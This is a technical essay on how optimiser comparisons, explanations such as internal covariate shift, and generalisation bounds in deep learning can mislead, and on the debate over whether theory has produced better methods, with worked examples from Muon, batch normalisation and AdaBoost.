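Wen and colleagues trained language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no further change helped. They defined an optimiser's speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount that optimiser used.

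Many earlier papers had run AdamW with the step size from GPT-3's recipe. On a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the step size made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a rival that beat untuned AdamW by that much was no better than a tuned AdamW. The developers of another rival, Sophia, did tune AdamW's step size, but their program did not fully shuffle the data, which made the best step size for AdamW much smaller. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

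Muon and other optimisers that use whole matrices were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the average score on ten standard tests was 67.0 per cent with Muon and 67.2 per cent with AdamW.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters and got a different ranking from Wen and colleagues. At the largest size, the clear leaders were MARS, the variance reduction method from an earlier section, and AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of the gradient to AdamW. Wen and colleagues had found only a small gain from MARS and a larger one from Muon.

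Wen and colleagues suggest that Semenov and colleagues' smaller batches favoured noise-reducing methods such as MARS. This fits poorly with Semenov and colleagues' own tests, in which MARS did poorly with small batches and improved as the batches grew. Differences in tuning are a more convincing explanation. Wen and colleagues searched larger step sizes, and they tuned a separate one for the layer that turns tokens into vectors, which improved Muon's results. Even with thousands of runs, the details of tuning can decide which method performs best.

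### Muon at larger scale

The largest comparison comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for any one token. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW, and it kept working with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. Test scores for the 72-billion-parameter model were mixed. Muon averaged 63.5 per cent on coding against 59.0 for AdamW, but 80.8 on mathematics against 84.0.

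Khona and colleagues chose step sizes that gave all optimisers' updates the same typical size, rather than searching for the best step size for each optimiser. This saves computation but may not suit every optimiser equally well. Their batches were also far larger than those of Wen and colleagues, so their results don't show whether Muon's gain shrinks with model size when everything else stays the same.

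Muon's gain over AdamW may also depend on weight decay. In networks with normalisation layers, the overall size of a weight matrix has little effect, so the effect of an update depends on how far it turns the matrix. An update of length 1 turns a matrix of length 100 by about 0.01 radians and one of length 50 by twice as much. Weight decay shrinks the matrices, so it indirectly sets the real step size. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, instead fixed the length of each matrix and each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's gain from about 10 per cent to between 20 and 30 per cent. On a public NanoGPT benchmark, however, a tuned Muon with ordinary weight decay reached practically the same loss as the fixed-length version in the same 3,325 steps.

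Which optimiser is faster can also depend on whether runs are compared at equal data or equal time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models, trying 23 settings for each. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal time, Muon was about 20 per cent better on images but AdamW was 3 to 7 per cent better on language, because Muon's updates took up more than half of the training time. This matters less in large runs, because Muon's update takes the same time however many tokens are in the batch, and these language models used only about 4,000 tokens per update.

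*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites faster convergence and better stability as reasons for using Muon on most of the model, while Mark Schmidt's tutorial mentions a team that tried newer optimisers and went back to AdamW. Overall, the evidence suggests that Muon has a real advantage, especially with large batches, but a smaller one than its first supporters reported.

### How claims become inflated

Tuning one optimiser more carefully than another can reverse their ranking. Suppose the old optimiser A reaches its lowest loss, 3.00, with a step size of 0.004, and the new optimiser B reaches its lowest loss, 3.02, with a step size of 0.001. For both, a step size d doublings away from the best one adds 0.01d² to the loss. If B's best step size is used for both, A's loss rises to 3.04 and B looks better.

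| Step size | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.09 | 3.03 |
| 0.001 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| 0.002 | 3.01 | 3.03 |
| 0.004 | 3.00 | 3.06 |
| 0.008 | 3.01 | 3.11 |

A is the better method. But if B's developers try all five step sizes for B and run A only at 0.001, because a popular recipe uses that value, they will measure 3.02 against 3.04 and report an improvement. Using the same step size for both doesn't make the test fair either, because B does better at 0.001 and A does better at 0.004.

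Random variation can also make a trick look better than it is. Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and the results from B's ten settings differ only by chance. If the developers compare the best of ten runs of B with a single run of A, B wins ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to have the lowest loss. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias.

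Giving each method the same number of trials is fairer but not conclusive, because some methods are harder to tune. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how much worse the average validation loss would be if a user tried only a random subset of the 23 settings.

| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% worse | 13.7% worse |
| 5 | 0.4% worse | 1.7% worse |
| 10 | 0.1% worse | 0.7% worse |

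With tuning and equal data, Muon's advantage on language was only 3 to 4 per cent. Someone with a single attempt would probably do better with AdamW. These figures depend on the choice of the 23 settings, and a narrower range around good values would have made either method look easier to tune.

The range of settings searched can even decide on its own which optimizer performs best. Adam divides each update by √v + ε. If ε is 1,000 and √v is around 0.1, Adam divides every parameter's update by almost the same number, so it behaves like SGD with momentum. A full search over Adam's settings, including ε, can therefore never do clearly worse than SGD with momentum, so if Adam clearly loses, the search was too narrow. Schmidt and colleagues cite a study by Choi and colleagues, who concluded that the search space may be "the single most important factor explaining the rankings".

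Testing at one scale can also miss failures that appear at another. SOAP, an optimiser related to Shampoo, applies Adam's update in a rotated coordinate system that it estimates from past gradients. The standard version updates the rotation only about every ten steps and leaves out the newest gradient. In Khona and colleagues' runs with large batches, this made the loss swing up and down on a model with 621 million parameters, but training recovered. At 8 billion parameters, training diverged. Updating the rotation at every step with the current gradient fixed the instability.

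Finally, researchers can choose which results to show. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times while the step size decays, so a chart that stops early may make the wrong optimiser look best. Semenov and colleagues found that many methods beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW caught up with several of them in longer ones.

### Batch normalisation

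A trick can work even if its explanation is wrong. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's values so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the current batch. If a unit's values for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, they become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The layer then multiplies them by a learned number and adds a second learned number.

*Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced a way to normalise the inputs to a network's layers. With it, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speedup to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", which is the change in later layers' inputs as the early layers learn. Later layers have to keep readjusting to this change, and normalisation was supposed to keep their inputs stable.

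Batch normalisation spread to most image networks, which is strong evidence that it works. The explanation that it works by keeping the inputs to each layer stable had no such support. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added random noise to the values after each batch normalisation layer and changed the average and spread of the noise at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with normal batch normalisation, and much better than the one without it, so stable inputs cannot be the main reason the method works.

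"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient changes less along each step and larger steps are safe. The paper's measurements supported this. However, the curvature of the loss during training also depends on the step size, as the edge of stability shows, so a smoother loss may not be the whole explanation.

A wrong explanation matters when people use it to decide where else to apply a trick. Batch normalisation works poorly with very small batches because the average of a few examples is unreliable. This limit follows from how the method computes its averages, but not from the claim that it works by reducing internal covariate shift. Language models usually rescale each token's values separately, which avoids the problem.

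### Five tests

In the essay *Which research results will generalize?*, Grosse (2014) argued that "A works better than B" is the kind of result least likely to hold elsewhere, while trade-offs between methods usually hold. In Grosse's example from object detection, replacing one program with another that solved the same convex problem caused a huge drop in performance. After a week, a colleague traced the drop to a different stopping rule.

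The evidence above suggests five tests for a piece of folklore:

1. It still helps when the baseline has had the same tuning.
2. Groups other than its inventors get the same result.
3. It still helps at a different model size, batch size and length of training.
4. It still helps without the tricks that usually accompany it, or people know which of them it needs.
5. Someone can say in advance where it will fail, and it does fail there.

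The fifth test is the hardest to pass by luck. Muon does fairly well on the first two and has mixed results on the third and fourth. The covariate shift explanation failed the fifth because it wrongly implied that the noisy network would train badly.

Learning-rate warm-up passes most of these tests. In one of Wen and colleagues' searches for AdamW, lengthening the warm-up from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, about five times the gain they required to keep a change. Semenov and colleagues, using different data and code, also found that warm-up length affects the final loss. They compared 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 steps, so their test doesn't show whether warm-up is better than none.

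Particular warm-up lengths do not transfer as well. The standard amount of training data is about 20 tokens per parameter, and one earlier recommendation was to warm up for a quarter of that. Semenov and colleagues found that shorter warm-ups were generally better. The best length also depended on the optimiser. Lion, which updates parameters by the sign of a running average, beat AdamW only with a warm-up of at least 8,000 steps. Wen and colleagues had to re-tune AdamW's warm-up as the model and the amount of data changed, but not Muon's.

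Warm-up does best on the fifth test. If it helps because curvature is high at the start of training, it should be unnecessary on quadratic functions, whose curvature is constant, and Mark Schmidt's tutorial confirms this. The explanation also implies that a method that chooses its own step sizes should start small. When researchers ran SGD with a rule that tests candidate step sizes on each batch, the rule produced something like a warm-up. Because nobody had built one in, this is better evidence than the many recipes that include one. It therefore makes sense to keep the warm-up but tune its length for the optimiser and model size.

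## How can one recognise a change that only makes a proof go through?

Some theorems in machine learning papers have little to do with why the method works. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt criticised this as "mathiness", a word they borrowed from the economist Paul Romer. Mathiness mixes formal and informal claims so loosely that readers can't tell which of them the mathematics supports.

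### Theorems written to impress

Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewing works, not endorsing the practice. Even equations that are hard to decipher tend to convince reviewers that a paper has technical depth.

One result is the spurious theorem, which authors add to lend authority to their experiments although it doesn't support the paper's main claims. Steinhardt gives an example from his own 2015 paper with Percy Liang, where a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" had little relevance to the learning algorithm. Lipton and Steinhardt also cite the convergence theorem for Adam, which covers only convex losses although the paper was mainly about non-convex ones.

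People also misuse theorems to defend heuristics. They often cite the no-free-lunch theorem to excuse methods without guarantees. The theorem is roughly that no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems, which does not rule out guarantees.

Lipton and Steinhardt recommend that authors ask whether they would rely on their own explanation to make predictions or to get a system working.

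### What cheap proofs do to a theorem's value

A theorem used to be at least a sign of skill. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis writes that a hard theorem certified that its author had found a new concept, because mathematicians rarely produced one without the other. Bessis thinks AI has ended this. *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Sontag, similarly lists certification and career signalling among the functions that journals are losing.

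Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, describe using AI agents to write a 50-page theory paper in three weeks instead of months. About a quarter of the agents' proofs were wrong. They also report that polished but poor papers were getting surprisingly far through review at machine learning conferences.

Computer checking rules out wrong proofs but not irrelevant ones. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) makes this distinction and reports that a short script was enough to produce a verified statement that nobody would want to know. Likewise, a verified proof that a modified optimiser converges is no evidence that the modification helps.

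AI systems may also produce many theorems with added conditions. *VALG* (2026) tested a system of AI agents on nine case studies from COLT 2026, a leading conference on learning theory. Two runs produced candidate theorems as general as the original questions required. The others covered special cases, restricted methods or problems with extra assumptions. Such an assumption may serve only to make the proof go through.

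Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls the new situation proof abundance and invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tao also warns that AI-written proofs can be too smooth, so that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a remedy, Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, proposes that authors list which assumptions each intermediate result uses and point out the weak links that stop the theorem from being stronger. For Adam, such a list would have shown that only one part of the proof, where the terms have to cancel, needs the effective step size to shrink.

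If computers check the proofs, reviewers can concentrate on what a theorem has to do with the method. Six questions help with that.

### Is the algorithm in the theorem the one people run?

In Kingma and Ba's theorem, Adam's step size shrinks like 1/√t, but many people keep it constant for much of training. A parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about one step size per update. With a constant step size of 0.001, it can move by 10 in 10,000 updates. If the step size starts at 0.001 and shrinks as in the theorem, it can move by only 0.2.

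So even on convex problems, a correct proof would have applied to a method that moves a fiftieth as far. To use the theorem as an explanation, someone would first have to show that the two versions behave alike.

### Does the method need the step that the proof needs?

The obvious test is to run the method with and without the change, tuning both versions equally. AMSGrad showed no consistent gain in such comparisons, and nobody had run one for the projection step in sparse coding when it was published.

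A more mixed result comes from the theory of generalisation, which tries to explain why models that fit their training examples also do well on new ones. Traditional theory requires regularisation (techniques that restrict the model) when there are more parameters than examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) switched regularisation off. They trained a small version of Inception, an image classifier with 1.65 million parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It fitted every training image in all four regularisation settings.

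| Accuracy on new images | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| With random crops | 89.05% | 89.31% |
| Without random crops | 86.03% | 85.75% |

Weight decay changed accuracy on new images by less than 0.3 points in either direction. Random crops, which in effect add training images, raised it by about three points. With neither, the network still classified almost 86 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Regularisation can help, but it can't be the main reason this network generalises.

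Tests like this can take too much computation. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that an influential paper on ImageNet classification combined several techniques without testing them separately, and that some of these techniques later proved unnecessary. The results were so important that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile.

### Do the assumptions hold when someone measures them?

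Tran and colleagues measured the assumptions behind convergence proofs and found that most of them did not hold for neural networks. Theories of generalisation also contain hidden assumptions that one can measure.

A generalisation bound is a theorem of the form

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + penalty

which holds with high probability over the choice of training examples. Many bounds for neural networks calculate the penalty from the size of the weights, because SGD may favour small weights without being told to. Up to constants and factors for the size of the network, the penalty is

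(product of the layers' norms × distance of the weights from their starting values) / (margin × √n)

Here n is the number of training examples, a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the margin is how much the correct class's score exceeds the next-best score. The distance is measured relative to the layers' norms.

The theorem holds for any weights, but the penalty shrinks with more data only if the numerator grows more slowly than √n. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured the quantities in the numerator for a five-layer network trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the norms grew in proportion to n, so the product alone outgrows the √n in the denominator.

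### Does the bound follow the data, the width and the noise?

In the same experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter found that the test error fell like 1/n^0.43, while two well-known bounds of this type rose at least as fast as n^0.68. A much cruder bound, which uses only the number of parameters, falls like 1/√n. The table shows the effect of using four times as much data.

| | Change with four times the data |
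|---|---|
| Measured test error | falls to 55% of its old value |
| Bound from the number of parameters | falls to 50% |
| Bounds from the size of the weights | rise to at least 257% |

The sophisticated bounds got the direction wrong, while the crude one was nearly right. The experiment used a batch size of one, and the weight-based bounds did better with larger batches.

The crude bound also doubles when the network's width doubles, although wider networks often make fewer errors. Corrupting the labels makes the real error much worse but leaves the bound unchanged. In 2019, Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no bound that was small, applied to the network SGD produces, and changed in the right direction with network size, label noise and the amount of data.

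### Does the bound rank methods in the order that experiments do?

Kim and Yun's result, in which momentum worsens the bound but often speeds up training, is one case of a bound ranking methods wrongly. Measures of generalisation can fail much more severely. One example is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route through the network. In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing.

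| Optimiser and step size | Path norm with little training data |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | about 100,000 |
| Adam, 0.01 | about 0.1 |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |

A bound proportional to the path norm would be about a million times smaller for the second network than for the others, even though the test error barely changed.

Raw weight sizes are a poor guide because they can grow without changing any predicted class. In a five-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying all weights by 10 multiplies every output by 100,000. The highest output stays the highest, so the predictions are the same, but the path norm also grows by a factor of 100,000. Dividing the path norm by the margin cancels this effect, but in the experiments the divided version was almost as unstable as the original.

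Another measure, from the PAC-Bayes family described below, was much less sensitive to the optimiser, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST as for CIFAR-10, which is much harder. Zhang and Louis recommend testing any new measure by varying the optimiser and step size, changing the difficulty of the data, and checking that the measure stabilises once the network fits its training set.

Zhang and Louis agree that the optimiser affects generalisation, but they think a good measure should depend on it only where the test error or the predictions also change.

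### Does the bound mean anything with real numbers in it?

A bound is vacuous if it is true but too weak to rule anything out. For a model with d parameters trained on n examples, the textbook penalty is of order √(d/n). With a million parameters and 50,000 images, this is √20, or about 4.5. The resulting upper bound on the error rate is about 450 per cent, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

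The reason for the large penalty is that the bound must hold for every model that training could have chosen. For a single model fixed in advance, the chance that its error on n random examples is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). If training can choose among N models, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most N times larger. Setting the result equal to a small probability δ gives the penalty

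ε = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose there are 50,000 images and the confidence level is 99 per cent. If the model has a million parameters and each can take only two values, N is 2^1,000,000 and the penalty is 2.6. With ordinary 32-bit numbers it is 15. A penalty of 0.1 requires ln N to be below about 1,000, so the model must fit in about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, using a code chosen before seeing the data.

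### The random-label experiment

Counting only the models that training can reach might help, since they may be a small, simple part of all possible models. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in the same 2016 paper by replacing the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with a random one. They kept the network, step sizes and other hyperparameters the same.

| Inception without regularisation | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
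|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random labels | 100% | 9.78% |

Random labels contain nothing to learn, so the network could only memorise them. It did so perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories without retuning. Networks also fitted images made of random noise.

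A generalisation bound cannot explain the low error on true labels if its penalty depends on the network, the training method and the number of examples, but not on the labels. In the run with random labels, the training error is zero and the error on new images is 90 per cent, so the penalty must be at least 0.9 for the theorem to be true. The penalty is the same for the true labels, so the theorem cannot guarantee an error below 90 per cent there, although the real error is 14 per cent. A sharper proof cannot fix this, because a smaller penalty would make the theorem false for random labels.

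The argument covers several standard measures of capacity. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on average, and for these networks it must be close to its maximum of 1. Uniform stability limits how much replacing one training example can change the model's loss on any example. It must hold for every dataset, including randomly labelled ones, so it can't explain good results on true labels either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks do not have a simple model class, even counting only the models that training effectively uses.

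A bound can avoid this argument if its penalty depends on the trained weights, which may be larger after training on random labels. But most such bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires training error and true error to be close for every model in some set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that for certain linear classifiers and wide networks, any uniform convergence bound is almost vacuous, even if the set contains only models that gradient descent produces and that make almost no errors.

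A linear classifier similar to theirs shows how this can happen. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1. Its inputs are one useful number, 0.063y, and a million random noise values whose squares add up to about 9. Training on 1,000 examples sets the weights to the sum of all examples, each multiplied by its label. An example's score is the weighted sum of its inputs, multiplied by its label, and the classifier is right if the score is positive.

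- A training example scores about 13, of which 4 comes from the useful number and 9 from its own noise, which the weights have memorised.
- A new example scores about 4, give or take 0.3, because its noise is unrelated to the weights. The classifier is almost always right.
- A training example with the sign of its noise reversed scores 4 − 9 = −5, so the classifier is wrong.

The reversed sample is just as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A bound that must hold for this classifier on nearly all likely samples therefore has to allow for a sample that the classifier gets entirely wrong. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence may still work for training with explicit regularisation.

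### Bounds below 100 per cent and what they cost

Researchers have since obtained non-vacuous bounds, mostly by proving the guarantee for a different model from the one trained. One approach compresses the network to a few bytes. Another, PAC-Bayes, bounds the error of a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q. The penalty in the bound grows with the difference between Q and a distribution P chosen without looking at the data. Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes in 2017 to get non-vacuous bounds for deep networks.

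Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, carry such guarantees over to the original network. If a stand-in model has an error rate of at most 20 per cent and the two models disagree on at most 15 per cent of images, the original has an error rate of at most 35 per cent. Measuring the disagreement requires no labels. The table gives their results for a ResNet18 with a test error of 5.84 per cent on CIFAR-10. All the bounds hold with 99 per cent confidence.

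| Bound | Error at most | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| From the size of the weights | 3.8 × 10²¹ % | Nothing extra |
| From dividing up the space of images | 90.6% | Held-out images |
| Selected examples | 57.1% | A stand-in trained on a few examples that an algorithm picks |
| Compression | 35.1% | A stand-in pretrained on half of the data, plus a compressed correction |
| PAC-Bayes | 28.1% | A stand-in with random weights, pretrained on 60 or 70 per cent of the data |
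| Random subset | 17.4% | A stand-in trained on a random subset and tested on the rest |

The last four bounds also measure disagreement on a fifth of the training images left after removing a validation set. The best one is in effect an ordinary test of the stand-in on unseen data. In the compression bound, the correction takes up about 30 bytes and barely improves the pretrained model, if at all. Nearly all the learning happens in the pretraining, which the bound doesn't explain.

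Counting the network's errors on 9,000 held-out labelled images would give a much better guarantee, an error rate of at most about 6.4 per cent with the same confidence. So the theoretical bounds are useful as guarantees mainly when labels are scarce. Otherwise their value depends on whether they explain why networks generalise.

Zhang and Louis are sceptical of tight compression bounds. They examined a 2022 method by Lotfi and colleagues, whose bounds were among the tightest. The compressed network made many errors on its own training data, and this training error grew with more data until it was close to the test error. The bound's complexity term hardly changed with more data on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The bound was tight mostly because the compressed network's training error was already large.

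Bounds for language models are weaker still. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active entries in a learned dictionary of features rather than the model's parameters. For GPT-2 Small, random guessing among its 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token. The model's measured loss is 7.37 bits, equivalent to guessing among 165 equally likely tokens. The bound needs 200,000 samples to reach 14.84 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 tokens. With 32,000 samples it is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than random guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for random guessing.

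Bounds are easier to get when training chooses among fewer options. Searching for the best 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives ln N of about 216. By the formula above, the penalty is 33 percentage points with 1,000 labelled examples but 105 points with 100, which makes the bound vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gets non-vacuous bounds from little data by giving some prompts more weight in advance, which lowers their penalty. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends such bounds to training in which a program can check the model's answers.

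### Harmless stand-ins and loose constants

A change made only for the proof can also be harmless and make it easier to see why a method works. The assumption in sparse coding that every step uses new samples is probably an example, since one algorithm also worked when it reused a single batch.

One can test whether a stand-in is harmless by running both versions and measuring how much they differ. Bazinet and colleagues did this for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. With 4 bits per weight, the best versions of the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2 disagreed with the originals on at most about 2 per cent of Amazon reviews. A theorem that guaranteed an error of at most 10 per cent for such a 4-bit model would guarantee at most about 12 per cent for the original. With 2 bits, the models got much worse. For the compressed stand-in on CIFAR-10, the disagreement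 term was 15 percentage points, more than twice the original network's error, so a theorem about the stand-in gives only a weak guarantee for the original.

Two methods can also give similar results for different reasons, so it helps to check whether the quantity the proof relies on behaves as the proof requires while the original method runs. In sparse coding, one could use data with a known dictionary to test whether the original method's updates point towards the true atoms.

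Loose constants require a different test, in which one fits the constant to a single measurement and checks whether the formula predicts others. If the digit-recognising network has an error of 4 per cent with 10,000 examples, the parameter-count bound with a fitted constant predicts 2.0 per cent with 40,000, and the measured trend gives 2.2 per cent. But the same formula wrongly predicts twice the error for a network twice as wide. It is therefore useful for deciding how much data to collect but not how wide to make the network.

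The theorem that Adam converges when β₂ is large enough is useful in the same way. Nobody can calculate its threshold for a real network, but users still learn to raise β₂ for smaller batches.

Zhang and Louis found a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. On simplified two-class versions of the datasets, the bound was close to the real error, fell with more data at about the right rate, rose steadily with label noise, and ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty. The bound does not depend on the optimiser, so it can help to explain why one dataset is harder than another but not why one training method beats another.

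## Has theory produced better methods?

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, for a ten-year-old paper on random features that had held up well. The method picks the first layer of a model at random and trains only the last layer, which makes training a convex problem. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy.

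### Alchemy and street lights

Rahimi granted that alchemists made real advances in metals, glass and dyes, but complained that machine learning practitioners could not explain why their methods worked and so could not predict when they would fail. In one of Rahimi's examples, a team's error rate jumped from under 25 per cent to almost 100 per cent after somebody changed how a software library rounded numbers. In the speech, Rahimi also mocked the covariate shift explanation of batch normalisation, which Santurkar and colleagues disproved the next year. Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, not a ban on unproven methods.

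Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering usually comes before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and study a complex one only when it matters in practice. His main evidence was the history of neural networks. Researchers abandoned them for more than ten years, although they worked, because they lacked the convergence guarantees that convex methods had. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

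That history is a good argument against requiring a proof before accepting a method. It is a weaker argument against Rahimi, who had not proposed such a requirement. Boaz Barak, who had worked on the sum-of-squares algorithm for sparse coding, took a middle position in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He thought LeCun was right when the goal is practical, and recalled that Jack Edmonds had warned against rigid criteria in the paper that introduced polynomial time. But he thought it could be sensible for someone who wants to understand the field to start with the cases theory can already explain and extend the theory from there.

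In *Use of Learning Theory*, John Langford defended learning theory in its crudest forms. Worst-case bounds tend to be loose, but considering them during design can make an algorithm behave roughly right and leave the details to tuning. It can also make an algorithm more automatic, so that non-experts can use it. Langford defended theory despite having met several people who thought it was only good for getting papers published, and having seen many papers in which it was an afterthought.

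Recht has since become more sceptical. Mark Schmidt's ICML tutorial quotes him as saying "I'm skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything". The tutorial also lists admired theoretical work that has had little effect on practice, including SGD methods that need no step size because they borrow strategies from betting on coin tosses. Other researchers Schmidt quotes are less sceptical. James Martens finds the theory still a bit relevant, mostly for the distinction between gradient-dominated and noise-dominated training.

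### The case for a scientific theory

In April 2026, fourteen researchers, including Jeremy Cohen of the edge of stability experiments, made the opposite case in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026). They concede that theory has little role in daily practice and that the training of large models "remains more alchemy than science". They expect a theory like those of physics, which predicts coarse quantities in the average case and which experiments can refute. This theory, which they call learning mechanics, would offer few worst-case guarantees.

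Their evidence includes the edge of stability and the scaling laws, which describe how the final loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, data and parameters. They admit that nobody can reliably calculate the exponents of these laws in advance, and that it is still unclear why some optimisers beat others. They answer the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory by saying that the success of deep learning is recent, and that researchers can now measure every weight and gradient of the networks they are trying to explain.

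The paper set off a debate on the forum LessWrong. One critic wrote in *Quick Paper Review* that the applications were weak for such a confident title. The critic thought the research had mostly explained facts that were already known, and that engineers who train language models had not found it useful. The exception was μP, a rule for scaling hyperparameters with the width of a network, but the critic thought experiments or a toy model could yield the same rule. A few days later the same critic published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The critic had believed μP was the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but then learned that it grew out of earlier research at Google Brain on how signals pass through random networks. The critic now thought the theory deserved more credit, as a line of work that accumulates results and makes predictions that come true,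 but still doubted that it would explain why trained networks generalise.

*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* rejects classical learning theory for its assumptions, limits, metrics and goals, and sees more promise in singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the loss. The more favourable *thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, points out that the basic laws are known from the start in deep learning, unlike in physics, and the hard part is working out their consequences. Barak, in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, suspects that no full theory exists.

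Much of this dispute is about the future, but several methods now in wide use began with a theorem or a derivation. Interior-point methods are the best-known case in linear programming, and machine learning has at least four such cases.

### AdaBoost

AdaBoost came from a theoretical question. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that does only slightly better than guessing can always be turned into one that is almost always right. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can, but his construction was too clumsy for practice. Yoav Freund and Schapire published AdaBoost five years later.

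The method combines many weak rules, such as "the email contains the word *free*". Each training example i has a label yᵢ of 1 or −1 and a weight dᵢ, and the n weights start out equal and always add up to 1. In every round a simple learner finds a rule h that does well on the weighted examples. If the examples it gets wrong have a total weight of ε, then

a = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε)

dᵢ ← dᵢ · exp(−a yᵢ h(xᵢ)) / Z

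where Z rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The final classifier is a vote in which each rule has a say of a.

Suppose there are ten examples, each with weight 0.1, and the first rule gets four of them wrong. Then ε = 0.4 and a = 0.20. The weight of each wrong example rises to 0.125 and the weight of each correct one falls to 0.083, so each group has a total weight of one half. On the new weights the old rule is no better than random guessing, so the learner has to find a different one.

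The proof takes a few lines. Let F(x) be the weighted sum of the votes. Multiplying out the updates, the weight of example i after all rounds is exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) divided by n and by the product of all the Zs. Since the weights add up to 1, the average of exp(−yᵢF(xᵢ)) over the examples equals that product. Every example that the vote gets wrong contributes at least 1 to the sum behind this average, so the share of wrong examples is at most the product. Each Z works out as 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which gives

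training error ≤ exp(−2 Σ (½ − εₜ)²)

where εₜ is the value of ε in round t. If every rule is right 60 per cent of the time on its weighted examples, the bound is 14 per cent after 100 rounds, 1.8 per cent after 200 and 0.25 per cent after 300. With 400 training examples or fewer, 0.25 per cent is less than one example, so the classifier makes no training errors at all.

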